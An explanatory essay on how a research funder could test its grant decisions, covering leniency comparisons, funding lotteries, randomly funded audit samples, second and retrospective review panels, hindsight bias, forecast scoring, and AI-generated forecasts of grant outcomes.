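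Invented numbers show how the method works. Suppose that a strict judge and a lenient judge each receive 1,000 defendants at random. The strict judge releases 600, of whom 60 fail to return for trial. The lenient judge releases 800, of whom 120 fail to return. Because the two groups of defendants were alike to begin with, the extra 60 failures must come from the lenient judge's 200 extra releases. Those defendants therefore failed to return 30% of the time, three times the rate among the people whom the strict judge released. In general,

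outcome rate among the extra cases = (y₂ − y₁) / (a₂ − a₁)

where a₁ and a₂ are the shares of all cases that the strict and generous deciders approve, and y₁ and y₂ are the shares of all cases that they approve and that then have the outcome in question. Here this is (0.12 − 0.06) / (0.8 − 0.6), or 0.30.

Suppose a funder randomly assigns 200 proposals to each of two grantmakers. One funds 20, of which 12 succeed, and the other funds 40, of which 20 succeed. The second grantmaker's 20 extra grants produced eight extra successes, a rate of 40%. If the money could not achieve more elsewhere, the stricter grantmaker is rejecting too many proposals.

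This calculation assumes that the generous grantmaker would have funded everything the strict one did. That seems unlikely for research, since each committee in the NeurIPS experiments rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Suppose the generous grantmaker would fund only ten of the strict one's 20 choices, and six of those ten succeed. Then 14 of the generous one's other 30 grants succeed (47%), as do six of the strict one's other ten (60%). The formula would still give 40%, which matches neither rate.

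The grantmaker must also affect the project only through the decision to fund it. A grantmaker who gives larger grants or spends more time advising grantees would distort the comparison. The method needs many cases, too. If each grantmaker reviewed 200 proposals, chance alone could put the estimate of 40% anywhere from below zero to above 90%. With 2,000 each, the range would still be about 23% to 57%. Courts handle enough defendants for this method, but few grantmakers ever see 2,000 proposals.

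A funder can still assign proposals to its grantmakers at random, which takes almost no extra work and would make the grantmakers' records comparable. NIH's institutes differ widely in how they use discretion, but their records aren't comparable because the institutes cover different diseases and fields and so have different applicants.

### Funding lotteries

A lottery among applicants ensures that winners and losers differ only by chance. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which fund unconventional ideas with about $100,000 each. Reviewers check short proposals for eligibility, and the council then draws lots until the money runs out. According to Ginther and Heggeness, the scheme accounts for 2% of the council's budget.

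Other funders randomize less. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots among proposals near the funding line when its panel cannot choose between them. The British Academy draws lots among the small grant applications that reviewers have judged good enough to fund, and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation has tried a similar draw.

Few results exist on what the winners went on to produce. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) compared winners and losers of the New Zealand lottery. According to HERC, the University of Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre, the trial covered 88 researchers over an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39), and the ratio for citations was 1.06 (0.79 to 1.43). A grant could therefore have cut publications by a third or raised them by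 more than a third. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, called the results inconclusive and the study a proof of concept. Clarke and colleagues are now working with the British Academy, whose first-year results showed more diversity among the people and institutions that received grants. Those results don't show whether the research was any better or worse.

A much larger lottery would measure the effect of a grant very well, but it would usually reveal less about the funder's judgment, because most funders draw only among proposals they consider about equally good. The Swiss foundation draws lots among near-ties, so the losers are proposals the panel would have been content to fund. Proposals the panel rejected outright never enter the draw. New Zealand's draw includes weaker proposals, but its reviewers check eligibility and do not have to rank them, so there may be no ranking to test.

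A funder could fix this by having reviewers score every eligible proposal before a wide draw, without using the scores in the decision. The winners would be a random sample of proposals at every score, so an auditor could check whether the higher-scoring ones did better. This is close to the test that Lindner and Nakamura described.

Ginther and Heggeness suggest a similar experiment on staff discretion. NIH would randomly divide its review groups into three sets. Staff would have complete freedom to choose among proposals from the first set. For the second, they would follow written rules and explain each departure from them. For the third, NIH would draw lots among proposals that scored above a threshold. This would compare three ways of choosing among the better proposals, but the worst-scoring ones would still go unfunded.

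### A random audit sample

To learn about clearly rejected proposals, a funder has to fund some of them. It would make its decisions as usual, then fund a few rejected proposals at random. A golden ticket would not work for this, because the reviewer chooses which proposal to rescue.

The chances need not be equal, but the funder must know them. If proposal i has a probability pᵢ of entering the audit sample, and Yᵢ is its result with funding, then an estimate of what all the rejected proposals would have produced is

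T = Σ Yᵢ / pᵢ

where the sum covers the proposals in the sample. A proposal that had a one in eight chance counts eight times, because it stands for itself and for seven others that the draw left out. On average over many draws, T equals the true total, without any assumption that rejected proposals resemble funded ones.

Suppose a funder rejects 100 proposals, 20 of them near misses. It wants to learn the most about the near misses, so it gives them a better chance of being funded after all than the other 80.

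| | Near misses | Clear rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected proposals | 20 | 80 |
| Chance of an audit grant | 1 in 2 | 1 in 8 |
| Audit grants | 10 | 10 |
| Successes among them | 4 | 1 |
| Weight of each success | 2 | 8 |
| Estimated successes if all had received grants | 8 | 8 |

The estimate is 16 successes among the 100 rejected proposals. Five of the 20 audit grants succeeded, but that 25% rate doesn't apply to the whole pile, because near misses make up half of the sample and only a fifth of the pile. Each clear rejection in the sample represents eight in the pile, so one more success among those sampled would have raised the estimate from 16 to 24.

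The Dutch medical school came close to running such an audit because its lottery gave rejected applicants a chance of admission that depended on their grades. Someone who knew those chances could estimate how the whole rejected group would have done by weighting the results of each student admitted through the lottery by the inverse of that student's chance. Vos and colleagues adjusted for grades instead, which answers the narrower question of whether selection added anything beyond grades.

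The sample can't represent proposals that had no chance of being drawn. A funder may well refuse to pay for projects it believes are dangerous or dishonest, but it should remove them before the draw and report how many it removed. The estimate then covers only the remaining proposals. If staff can veto a proposal after the draw because they find it embarrassing, the sample is no longer random.

The people who later judge the results should also not know which grants came from the audit. Someone who knows that a panel rejected a project may look harder for its faults. Staff who manage the grants could also bias the results by giving audit projects less help.

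### The cost, and whether it is a waste

The F32 fellowships that Ginther and Heggeness studied cost about $60,000 each, so 20 audit grants at that price would cost $1.2 million. Suppose the funder chose the 20 at random from its rejected proposals and none succeeded. If the success rate among all the rejected proposals were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p reaches 0.139. The funder could therefore rule out success rates above about 14% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

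| Audit grants | Cost at $60,000 each | Highest plausible success rate if none succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1.2 million | 14% |
| 50 | $3 million | 6% |
| 100 | $6 million | 3% |

Whether 14% is precise enough depends on the decision. If the funder's weakest regular grants succeed 30% of the time, even the smallest audit would show that the rejected proposals were worse on average. It would also distinguish the good chooser in the earlier example, which could expect two successes from 20 such grants, from the poor chooser, which could expect ten. If an auditor called any funder with six or more successes a poor chooser, the auditor would misjudge the poor chooser only about 1% of the time and the good one less often.

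One objection to the audit is that the funder would knowingly spend $1.2 million on proposals its own reviewers thought poor, while better ones went unfunded. The real cost is lower, because some of the rejected proposals would probably succeed. Suppose that 30% of the weakest regular grants succeed and 10% of the audit grants do. The audit then produces two successes where the same money would otherwise have produced six. The real cost of the audit is the roughly $800,000 needed to replace the four missing successes by funding more grants like the weakest regular ones. If the rejected proposals do as well as the weakest regular grants, the funder loses no successes and learns that its reviewers were not helping it choose between proposals near the funding cutoff.

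The audit is therefore most expensive for a funder that already chooses well, which gains little except the assurance that it does. For a funder that gives away $20 million a year, a 1% improvement in what its grants achieve would be worth $200,000 a year, enough to cover an $800,000 audit in four years. But an audit leads to an improvement only if the funder is prepared to change how it chooses. A funder that would keep the same reviewers and the same cutoff regardless of the result should not pay for one. A funder that makes 20 grants a year could hardly afford 20 more for an audit, and might do better to follow up a random sample of its rejected applicants without funding them.

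An audit could draw only from rejected proposals near the funding line. These are probably almost as good as the weakest grants, so funding them would sacrifice little, and they are the ones a small change in the budget would affect. NIH did roughly this with its stimulus money, except that staff chose the proposals. Such an audit would show whether the line is in the right place but would leave the other rejected proposals unexamined.

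Rare successes are harder to detect. If one rejected proposal in 100 would have led to a breakthrough worth more than all the others together, an audit of 20 would have about an 82% chance of including none of them. The average result would then look poor, and the funder would wrongly conclude that it had missed nothing important. It would take about 300 audit grants, costing $18 million, to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

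## Second panels and retrospective expert panels

A funder that does not want to pay for rejected proposals can still ask other experts to judge them. The experts might reread the original proposals without knowing what happened afterwards, or review the decisions knowing the results. Both go by names like "expert review", but they test different things.

| | Second panel | Retrospective panel |
|---|---|---|
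| What the experts see | The proposal as submitted | A record of what followed |
| What they can show | Whether other reviewers would have decided the same way | What the work turned out to be worth |
| Main weakness | Two panels can agree and both be wrong | Knowing the result changes how the decision looks |

Neither type of panel observes what a rejected project would have achieved with the grant. A second panel only adds another forecast of it, and a retrospective panel sees what the applicant did without the grant.

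### Rereading proposals to the US National Science Foundation

In 1981 Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon published a test of decisions by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which Harnad (1985) describes in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*. They took 25 funded and 25 rejected proposals in each of three fields (chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics) and sent them to new reviewers, about four for each proposal. They then ranked the 50 proposals in each field by the old ratings and by the new ones, and counted a reversal of NSF's decision when a proposal was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. They found reversals in 25% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses, and concluded that a proposal's success depended about half on the luck of which reviewers it got.

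Harnad thought "reversal" was too strong a word. NSF's program directors also read the reviewers' comments, so nobody knows what they would have decided with the new reviews. Half the proposals in the sample had been funded, while NSF had funded only 36 to 41% of new proposals in these fields in 1975. He also argued that the reversals added nothing to the less dramatic finding that the old and new average ratings correlated at 0.60 to 0.66.

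He seems to be right about this last point. If ratings follow a bell curve, two rankings with correlation r will place a fraction arccos(r)/π of the proposals in opposite halves. For these correlations the fraction is 27 to 30%, close to the 25% that Cole and colleagues counted. But luck can still affect a proposal's rank a lot when the correlation is 0.6, and checking whether rankings agree on the top half is a lenient test for a funder that can pay for only one proposal in five.

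The new reviewers also gave ratings about 7% lower on average, possibly because they knew no money depended on their ratings. An auditor who applied the original cutoff score to the new ratings would have concluded, perhaps wrongly, that the first reviewers were too generous. Comparing ranks instead of scores avoids this problem.

### Simulated panels in Australia

Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, studied 2,705 proposals that Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council considered in 2009. Because they had no second panel, they simulated slightly different panels by drawing at random, with replacement, from the scores that each proposal's seven to 13 panel members had given it. The harshest member's score might count twice in one simulated panel and not at all in another. They repeated this many times and recorded each proposal's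 best and worst rank.

| | Above the line in every simulation | Sometimes above it | Never above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally funded (620) | 255 | 365 | 0 |
| Originally rejected (2,085) | 0 | 423 | 1,662 |

The 365 proposals in the middle of the first row are 59% of those the council funded. A proposal that fell below the line in a single simulation counts the same as one that fell below it half the time, so 59% is not an estimate of the share of funded proposals that a second panel would have rejected.

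The simulation probably also understates the disagreement because the members of a panel had all heard the same discussion, usually led by the same two people. Graves and colleagues expected two separate panels to differ more than their simulated ones did. They suggested giving the same proposals to two panels without telling either whether its scores would count. The NeurIPS organizers did roughly this with papers a few years later.

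### How much agreement to expect

The usual measure of agreement is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between proposals and not from the reviewers or chance. It is also the correlation to expect between the average scores of two similar panels. Reliability rises with the number of reviewers. If one reviewer's score has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has

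R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Published estimates of reliability differ widely. In an experiment that Elizabeth Pier and colleagues reported in 2018, 43 reviewers scored 25 real NIH applications and showed no agreement. Discussion increased agreement within each mock panel but not between panels.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, argue that this result is weak evidence about peer review as a whole. NIH had funded all 25 applications on their first or second submission, so they came from roughly the top 18%. When proposals hardly differ in quality, almost all the variation in scores has to come from the reviewers, which is range restriction again. Erosheva and colleagues estimated reliability above 0.6 in a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications of all quality levels, and in 72 applications to a smaller biomedical program.

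Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) came closer to rereading rejected work in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* They replaced the applicants' names with invented ones and had 412 scientists review 48 proposals, with about 26 reviews of each. NIH had rejected half of the proposals. Since NIH releases information only about funded proposals, they had to ask grant holders for the original, rejected versions of applications that later succeeded. They estimated that three reviewers give a reliability of 0.2, and that a funder would need 12 to reach 0.5.

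That is probably too low for NIH proposals as a whole, because every one of these rejected proposals was good enough to win funding after revision. The reviewers also did not discuss the proposals, and discussion might have improved their scores. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) used the largest data set, 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders, and found average reliabilities between 0.50 and 0.65.

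An auditor needs such figures to interpret a second panel's disagreement. The next table assumes two equally good panels whose scores follow bell curves, and a funder that pays for the top fifth of its proposals.

| Reliability of each panel | Share of one panel's choices that the other would also fund |
|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 20% |
| 0.2 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 44% |
| 0.65 | 53% |
| 0.8 | about 65% |

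Even if a second panel would have rejected half of a funder's grants, the funder may have chosen as well as anyone could with so few reviewers. A better test uses two fresh panels. If the original decisions match each fresh panel about as well as the fresh panels match each other, the funder's reviewers were no more unusual than the others. If the fresh panels agree with each other much more than with the funder, the funder has either a noisier process or tastes that other experts do not share.

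Reviewers disagree more about top-scoring applications than about poorer ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* found that pairs of reviewers put 81 to 82% of the poorer applications on the same side of a hypothetical funding line, but only 33 to 35% of the top-scoring ones. A second panel will therefore mostly confirm clear rejections, and its verdict on a near miss deserves much less weight.

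### Why agreement is not correctness

A panel's score for a proposal can be thought of as the proposal's true merit, plus a bias that other panels share, plus noise of its own. Reviewers everywhere might favor famous laboratories, for example. If M, B and E are the variances of these three parts, and the parts are unrelated, then

agreement between panels = (M + B) / (M + B + E)

correlation with merit = √(M / (M + B + E))

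The shared bias raises the first figure and lowers the second. In this invented case, the panels that agree more are the worse judges:

| | Noisy panels | Biased panels |
|---|---|---|
| Merit (M) | 1 | 1 |
| Shared bias (B) | 0 | 1 |
| Noise (E) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Agreement between panels | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Correlation with merit | 0.71 | 0.63 |

There is a hint of this in the data from Forscher and colleagues. Reviewers agreed more about the quality of the investigator than about any other NIH scoring criterion, perhaps because they could count past papers and grants. Reviewers can agree on those counts whether or not the counts predict who will do the best work next.

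Disagreement can also be useful. A statistician and a biologist may see different faults in the same proposal, and Harnad considered some disagreement essential to science. Hesselberg and colleagues say that very high agreement could mean the reviewers are too alike to notice each other's oversights. But they point out that too much disagreement makes the result unreliable, even if every reviewer has a good reason for their score.

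Agreement between panels puts an upper limit on how well their scores can track merit. If the panels share no bias, a panel's correlation with merit is the square root of its reliability, and shared bias can only lower it. A panel with a reliability of 0.2 therefore can't have a correlation with merit above 0.45. A second panel can show that a funder's scores are too noisy to be good, but it can't confirm that they are good, because both panels may share a bias.

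### Open Philanthropy's second look at NIH's rejections

Open Philanthropy, a US philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, went further and offered to fund proposals that another funder had rejected. NIH's Transformative Research Award, for unusually risky and original projects, funds 8 to 12 of the 150 to 300 proposals it receives each year. In October 2016, NIH wrote to that year's unsuccessful applicants on Open Philanthropy's behalf, inviting them to send it the same proposals and NIH's reviews. According to Open Philanthropy's *Scientific Research Grants from the 2016 NIH Transformative Research Award RFP*, 120 of them did, more than half of the original applicants.

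The four core reviewers each read all 120 abstracts, and as a group they kept 73. One or two of them then wrote an evaluation of each remaining proposal, which took three to four hours. They passed about 20 proposals to the foundation's decision-makers and sought outside reviews and rough impact estimates for some of these. The foundation funded four projects for $10.8 million in total. The whole process took about a year. The written evaluations would have taken at most about 600 hours, or $60,000 at $100 an hour, compared with $1.2 million for the 20 audit grants described earlier.

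Open Philanthropy found "very little correlation" between its evaluations and NIH's. NIH had advanced 44% of the 73 proposals that survived the foundation's first stage to the second stage of its own review, and 40% of the foundation's final 15. About half of the proposals the foundation dropped at its first stage had also failed to advance at NIH, about the same share as among those it kept (Youngs 2017, *Our 'Second Chance' Program for NIH Transformative Research Applicants*).

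The 120 proposals did not include the ones NIH had liked best, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that NIH's reviewers were choosing almost at random. The foundation's staff later checked those by scoring the public abstracts of NIH's 12 winners. The abstracts averaged 3.6 out of 5, and all 12 would have passed the first stage. Only 61% of the rejected proposals had passed it, and at that rate all 12 would pass about 0.3% of the time. The two funders therefore seem to have agreed about the best proposals and disagreed about the rest.

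The staff scored the winners separately, though. Open Philanthropy describes the scoring as blind, but that may only mean staff did not see each other's scores. If so, they may have scored the 12 winners higher because they knew NIH had picked them. Mixing the winners' abstracts in with the other 120 at the start would have made the comparison much cleaner.

The foundation also had NIH's reviews of the rejected proposals, so its assessment was not blind. That should have made the two sets of judgments more alike, which makes their low correlation more notable. A difference in aims probably explains some of it. Youngs says the foundation wanted the largest humanitarian benefit, whether or not a project would overturn a scientific paradigm. A proposal that NIH was right to reject by its own standards could therefore be a good grant for another funder.

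For the same reason, the four grants show only that a funder with different aims wanted to fund about 3% of the rejected proposals it read, not that NIH was wrong to reject those four. The foundation also found many of the proposals rather conventional, and suspected that applicants had toned down their ideas to get past a panel. A second review can't recover ideas that applicants never wrote down. Youngs was confident that the foundation had also failed to fund deserving projects, although its staff disagreed about which ones.

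The foundation gave the largest grant, $6.4 million, to a trial of a vaccine meant to prevent cancer in dogs. Calviri (2024), the company developing the vaccine, announced that the five-year trial of more than 800 dogs had finished in May 2024 with no significant adverse events from the vaccine. It called the early results encouraging and had begun producing an improved version, but it was still analyzing whether the vaccinated dogs had less cancer. One of the trial's leaders thanked the foundation for taking a chance "where no one else would". The trial shows what this rejected project did with a grant. If no one else would have funded it, following the applicant without a grant would have revealed very little about the project.

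### Panels that know the results

Retrospective panels judge research by its results. In Project Retrosight, which reported in 2011, RAND Europe and its partners studied 29 grants for research on heart disease and stroke, awarded in Australia, Canada and the UK between 1989 and 1993. They drew the grants at random within categories to include work with high and low impact. For each grant they wrote a case study that followed the people and ideas up to the time of the study, and raters scored the case studies for several kinds of benefit, including new knowledge, better health and economic gains. Grants that scored well for new knowledge did not tend to score well for wider benefits, which is a reason not to rely on citations alone.

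All 29 were funded grants, so the project could not compare them with proposals the funders had rejected. An auditor could add rejected proposals to such a study, but the raters would then usually be comparing work done with the grant to work done without it. Case studies of rejected projects would also tend to be less detailed, since people who abandon an idea leave fewer documents, and a rater could easily mistake missing documents for poor work.

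Knowing the results helps a panel judge what the work was worth, but makes it harder to judge whether the funder decided sensibly, for two reasons that psychologists have shown in experiments.

In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the chances of four possible outcomes. People who were not told how the war ended gave a British victory about a one in three chance. People who were told that the British had won put the chance at more than half, even though they were asked to judge from the passage alone. When Fischhoff told people that one of the other outcomes had occurred, they likewise gave that outcome a higher chance. Being told an ending also changed which facts in the passage people considered relevant. Both effects are forms of hindsight bias.

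Outcome bias can appear even when everyone agrees on the odds. In experiments by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988), people read about a surgeon who decided on a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. They rated the decision as better when the patient lived than when the patient died, although the surgeon knew the same things in both cases. When asked, most said the outcome should not affect their rating, so a warning to ignore the result is unlikely to be enough.

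### Keeping the result from the panel

The obvious remedy is to hide the result until the panel has judged the decision. The auditor gives each panelist only what the funder had at the time: the proposal as submitted, the applicant's CV, and any references or reviews. Panelists should score the proposal before they see the reviews, so that their judgment of it is independent. They then need the reviews to judge whether the funder used its information sensibly.

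The file should mix funded and rejected proposals, in an order that doesn't reveal which are which. A panel that knows it is reading rejected proposals may look for reasons to reject them or for overlooked merit, depending on its mood and what it thinks the auditor hopes to find. Panelists should submit scores before any discussion, because the mock NIH panels suggest that discussion brings panelists into agreement with each other but not with other panels. The auditor can then reveal the results and separately ask the panel what the work was worth.

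Even after these steps, a panelist may recognize a proposal, especially if it led to something famous. Forscher and colleagues replaced applicants' names and excluded reviewers who noticed that the names were invented, but changing the name doesn't disguise a well-known idea. An auditor should at least ask panelists which proposals they recognized and report the results with and without those. Removing names also prevents panelists from considering who the applicant was, which matters if the funder based its decision partly on the person.

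It is even harder to restrict panelists to what was known about the field at the time of the decision. Someone who reads a ten-year-old proposal knows which methods later worked, even if they have never heard of the project, and an AI model used as a rereader has the same problem if its training data includes later results. Rereading within a few months of the decision mostly avoids this. For older proposals, the auditor could measure the bias by telling a random half of the panelists how the projects turned out, as Fischhoff did, and comparing their ratings with the other half's. If the ratings barely differ, specific knowledge of the results has little effect on them, though the blinded ratings may still contain some hindsight.

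### Who should be on the panel

Records from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a very large Danish funder of medical research, offer some evidence about which reviewers predict best. In *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) analyzed 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 accepted and rejected proposals from 2012 to 2018. Reviewers had scored the proposals independently before meeting. For each evaluation, Franzoni and colleagues used a language model to measure how closely the proposal resembled the reviewer's own papers. They classed the quarter with the closest match as expert evaluations.

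Scores as a whole predicted later results weakly at best, but expert scores did much better. When an expert scored a proposal lower by one fifth of the scale, the resulting project had on average 20% fewer publications and 63% fewer citations. Scores from other reviewers had no significant relation to results. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had somewhat more influence on funding decisions, but their scores were no better at predicting results.

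The data include rejected proposals, but results were available only for funded ones, so this study also has the selective labels problem. Franzoni and colleagues tried to correct for it by first estimating each proposal's chance of funding, then using that estimate to adjust the relation between scores and results. This method requires a variable that affects which proposals get funded but is otherwise unrelated to the quality of the funded projects. They used the number of proposals a reviewer had to score that month, since busy reviewers make noisier judgments.

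This choice is open to doubt because workload depended mainly on the number of applicants. Busy months may therefore have had stiffer competition, which may have produced better winners. The finding about expertise also appeared without the correction, which is some reassurance that it does not depend on this choice, but that simpler analysis uses only funded proposals.

Franzoni and colleagues divided the scale into fifths and compared where each reviewer had placed a proposal with where its results later fell. Experts were more accurate than other reviewers when they gave poor scores, but less accurate when they gave the best ones. They seem to overrate some proposals in their own area, perhaps because they value the area more than others do or want it to be funded.

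Differences between the projects themselves may explain part of this pattern. Funded proposals that experts had evaluated did worse on average on all four measures of results, including field-adjusted citations. If such projects generally score lower, whoever reviews them, pessimistic forecasts will be right more often than optimistic ones. Experts would then look accurate when they say no and too hopeful when they say yes, even if they had no bias toward their own subject.

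Panelists for an audit should probably be chosen for close knowledge of the proposal's subject, with little weight given to prestige. If they are enthusiastic about a rejected proposal, someone from a neighboring area who has less reason to want the subject funded should check their judgment. The auditor should not choose reviewers for how well they agree, because Hesselberg and colleagues found slightly more disagreement among reviewers picked for their expertise than among general panel members. A funder that dropped the reviewers who disagreed most with the others might lose some of its best forecasters.

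Close expertise also conflicts with blinding. The people who know a subject best are the most likely to recognize an old proposal, to know what became of its author, or to have sat on the original panel. A small field may have almost no experts who don't already know the result. An auditor there could ask close experts to check particular technical claims, without saying which proposal they came from, and leave the overall score to people whose expertise is slightly further from the subject.

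## Forecasts and AI reviewers in place of missing outcomes

A grantmaker can guard against hindsight bias by writing down what they expect before they make a grant. Each forecast should include a result, a date and a probability, such as a 70% chance that the team will publish its dataset by the end of next year. One forecast shows little, because events with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. But several hundred forecasts can show how well a grantmaker judges projects, without relying on a panel that already knows the results to assess their decisions.

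### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on at every other level. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the results:

BS = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the chance the forecaster gave event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Suppose two grantmakers each forecast whether ten grants will succeed, and five do.

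| | Forecasts | Successes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grantmaker | 50% for all ten | 5 of 10 | 0.25 |
| Second grantmaker | 80% for five, 20% for the other five | 4 of 5, then 1 of 5 | 0.16 |

Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second could tell better grants from worse ones. Forecasters call this ability resolution, and a funder choosing between proposals needs it more than calibration.

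### Two funders' records

Open Philanthropy began recording numerical forecasts about its grants in early 2016, according to its page *Internal Forecasts*. Prieto (2022) reports in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* that staff had made 2,850 forecasts by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that had come due, they had scored 743 as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would produce.

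The forecasts were fairly well calibrated, except that events given a chance above 90% happened only slightly more than half the time. Only eight scored forecasts were that confident, but a calibrated forecaster would rarely miss so many of them. Resolution was weaker, at 0.037 out of a maximum of 0.25. A calibrated forecaster would get about the same figure by giving half the events a 69% chance and the other half a 31% chance. Prieto says staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes.

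The record may make the staff's forecasts look more accurate than they were, because the person who chose the question usually also decided later whether the event had happened. Some forecasts were about the foundation's own behavior, such as an 80% chance that it would want to renew a grant. Such a forecast can come true because staff remain enthusiastic, regardless of how good the work is.

The charity evaluator GiveWell published a more recent record, *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), which covers the 198 forecasts that had results, out of 660 it made between 2021 and 2023. Its forecasts were slightly too low for events it thought unlikely and slightly too high for events it thought likely. In the 10 to 20% range, for example, the average forecast was 17%, but the events happened 25% of the time. GiveWell could not score some forecasts on time because they depended on analyses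 it had not finished.

Neither record helps with rejected proposals. Open Philanthropy, for example, enters a forecast in its database only after approving the grant.

### Forecasts that never resolve

A funder could also ask its staff how likely each rejected project would be to succeed if funded. But nobody can score these forecasts because the funder doesn't fund the projects, so a grantmaker could give every rejected proposal a 5% chance of success and never be proved wrong.

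This also gives forecasters a reason to mislead. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who will hire one of two developers and pays experts to improve forecasts of whether each would finish on time. The current forecasts are 60% for A and 80% for B. An expert who believes the true chances are 70% and 80% can earn money only by correcting the forecast for A, and only if the manager hires A. The expert therefore gains by pretending that B is incompetent. Similarly, a grantmaker who wants a good forecasting record could advise against any proposal whose result seems hard to predict.

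Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring system can reliably reward honest forecasts in this situation only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The simplest such system divides the usual score by that chance, the same weighting an auditor would apply to a random audit sample. A forecast for a proposal with a 5% chance of funding then counts 20 times if the proposal is funded and not at all otherwise. On average it counts once, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the decision. But very small chances produce very large scores, so if forecasters are paid by score, the funder's maximum possible payment grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

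Funding a few rejected proposals at random would meet this condition, and it could test a funder's forecasts even if nobody is paid for forecasting. Suppose staff give each of 100 rejected proposals a 10% chance of success, and the funder then picks 20 of them at random to fund. If six succeed, the forecasts were almost certainly too low, because six or more successes would occur only about 1% of the time if 10% were right.

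Random funding also removes a second problem, which is that conditional probabilities are not causal, as the essay *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* puts it. A forecast of what will happen "if this project is funded" reflects what the funding decision would reveal about the project. A careful funder probably saw something good in a project it funds, so the forecast rises even if the money makes no difference. A lottery's choice reveals nothing about the project, so it doesn't raise the forecast in this way.

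### Eighteen AI safety proposals at three levels of funding

In August 2026 FutureSearch, a company that makes an AI forecasting tool, tried to separate the effect of funding from how promising a project already was. It used the tool on 18 AI safety proposals that were publicly seeking donations at the end of July. For each proposal, the tool forecast the same outcome three times, assuming in turn that a donor gave nothing, part of the request or all of it.

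The outcome had to be comparable across very different projects. FutureSearch asked whether, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would take a costly, publicly documented action that relied on the project's new work. It then made the question specific to each proposal, as in these five cases:

| Organization and outcome | Full request | No donation | Part | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI: 250 members of parliament in G7 countries outside the US back its campaign statements | $1 million | 39% | 54% | 70% |
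| AI Safety Camp: recognized safety organizations or researchers adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 20% | 26% |
| Forethought: two official policy documents cite its new research as a basis for action | $2.9 million | 12% | 15% | 21% |
| Timaeus: two unaffiliated safety organizations or researchers use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 47% | 49% |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism: two official government proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 79% | 81% |

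Full funding raised the forecasts by between 3 and 31 percentage points, with a median of 13. Tarbell was forecast to be the most likely to reach its outcome, but the donation barely changed its chances. ControlAI's forecast rose the most. A funder that wants to back likely successes would therefore draw different conclusions from these forecasts than one that wants its money to make a difference. The increases alone don't rank the proposals, because the outcomes differ in value and the requests differ in size.

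FutureSearch excluded proposals that did not fit this kind of outcome, including Mox, which it describes as a community resource, and Doom Debates, which aims to raise awareness of AI risk. A funder that relied on such forecasts could end up favoring work that produces citations and signatures.

Even among the 18, a low forecast often reflects how hard the outcome is to document. According to the explanation for Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, many AI companies and government institutes already use its tools privately but seldom name them in public. Some proposals were also out of date. Timaeus had merged into a larger organization since posting its request, which helps explain why the donation made so little difference to its forecast.

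The results in 2028 will be weak evidence of whether the estimated effects of money were right. The forecasts add up to about six successes if none of the 18 projects receives a donation and between eight and nine if all are fully funded. Chance alone could easily move either total by two. Donors will also choose which projects to support, so the funded ones will probably differ from the rest in other ways.

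### Language models against human experts

Language models have quickly improved at general forecasting. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that the best models scored better than the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus but well below expert forecasters. By November 2026, Vivalt had cited evidence in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* that AI was beating humans at forecasting geopolitical events.

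Vivalt asked models to predict the results of economics experiments from their published plans. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect in the other papers. That test had no human forecasters, but *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, found that the much older GPT-4 predicted the results of survey experiments at least as well as people did. Results in the natural sciences look harder to predict. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted between 14% and 26% of experimental outcomes correctly, compared with about 20% for human experts, and the models could not distinguish their reliable predictions from their unreliable ones.

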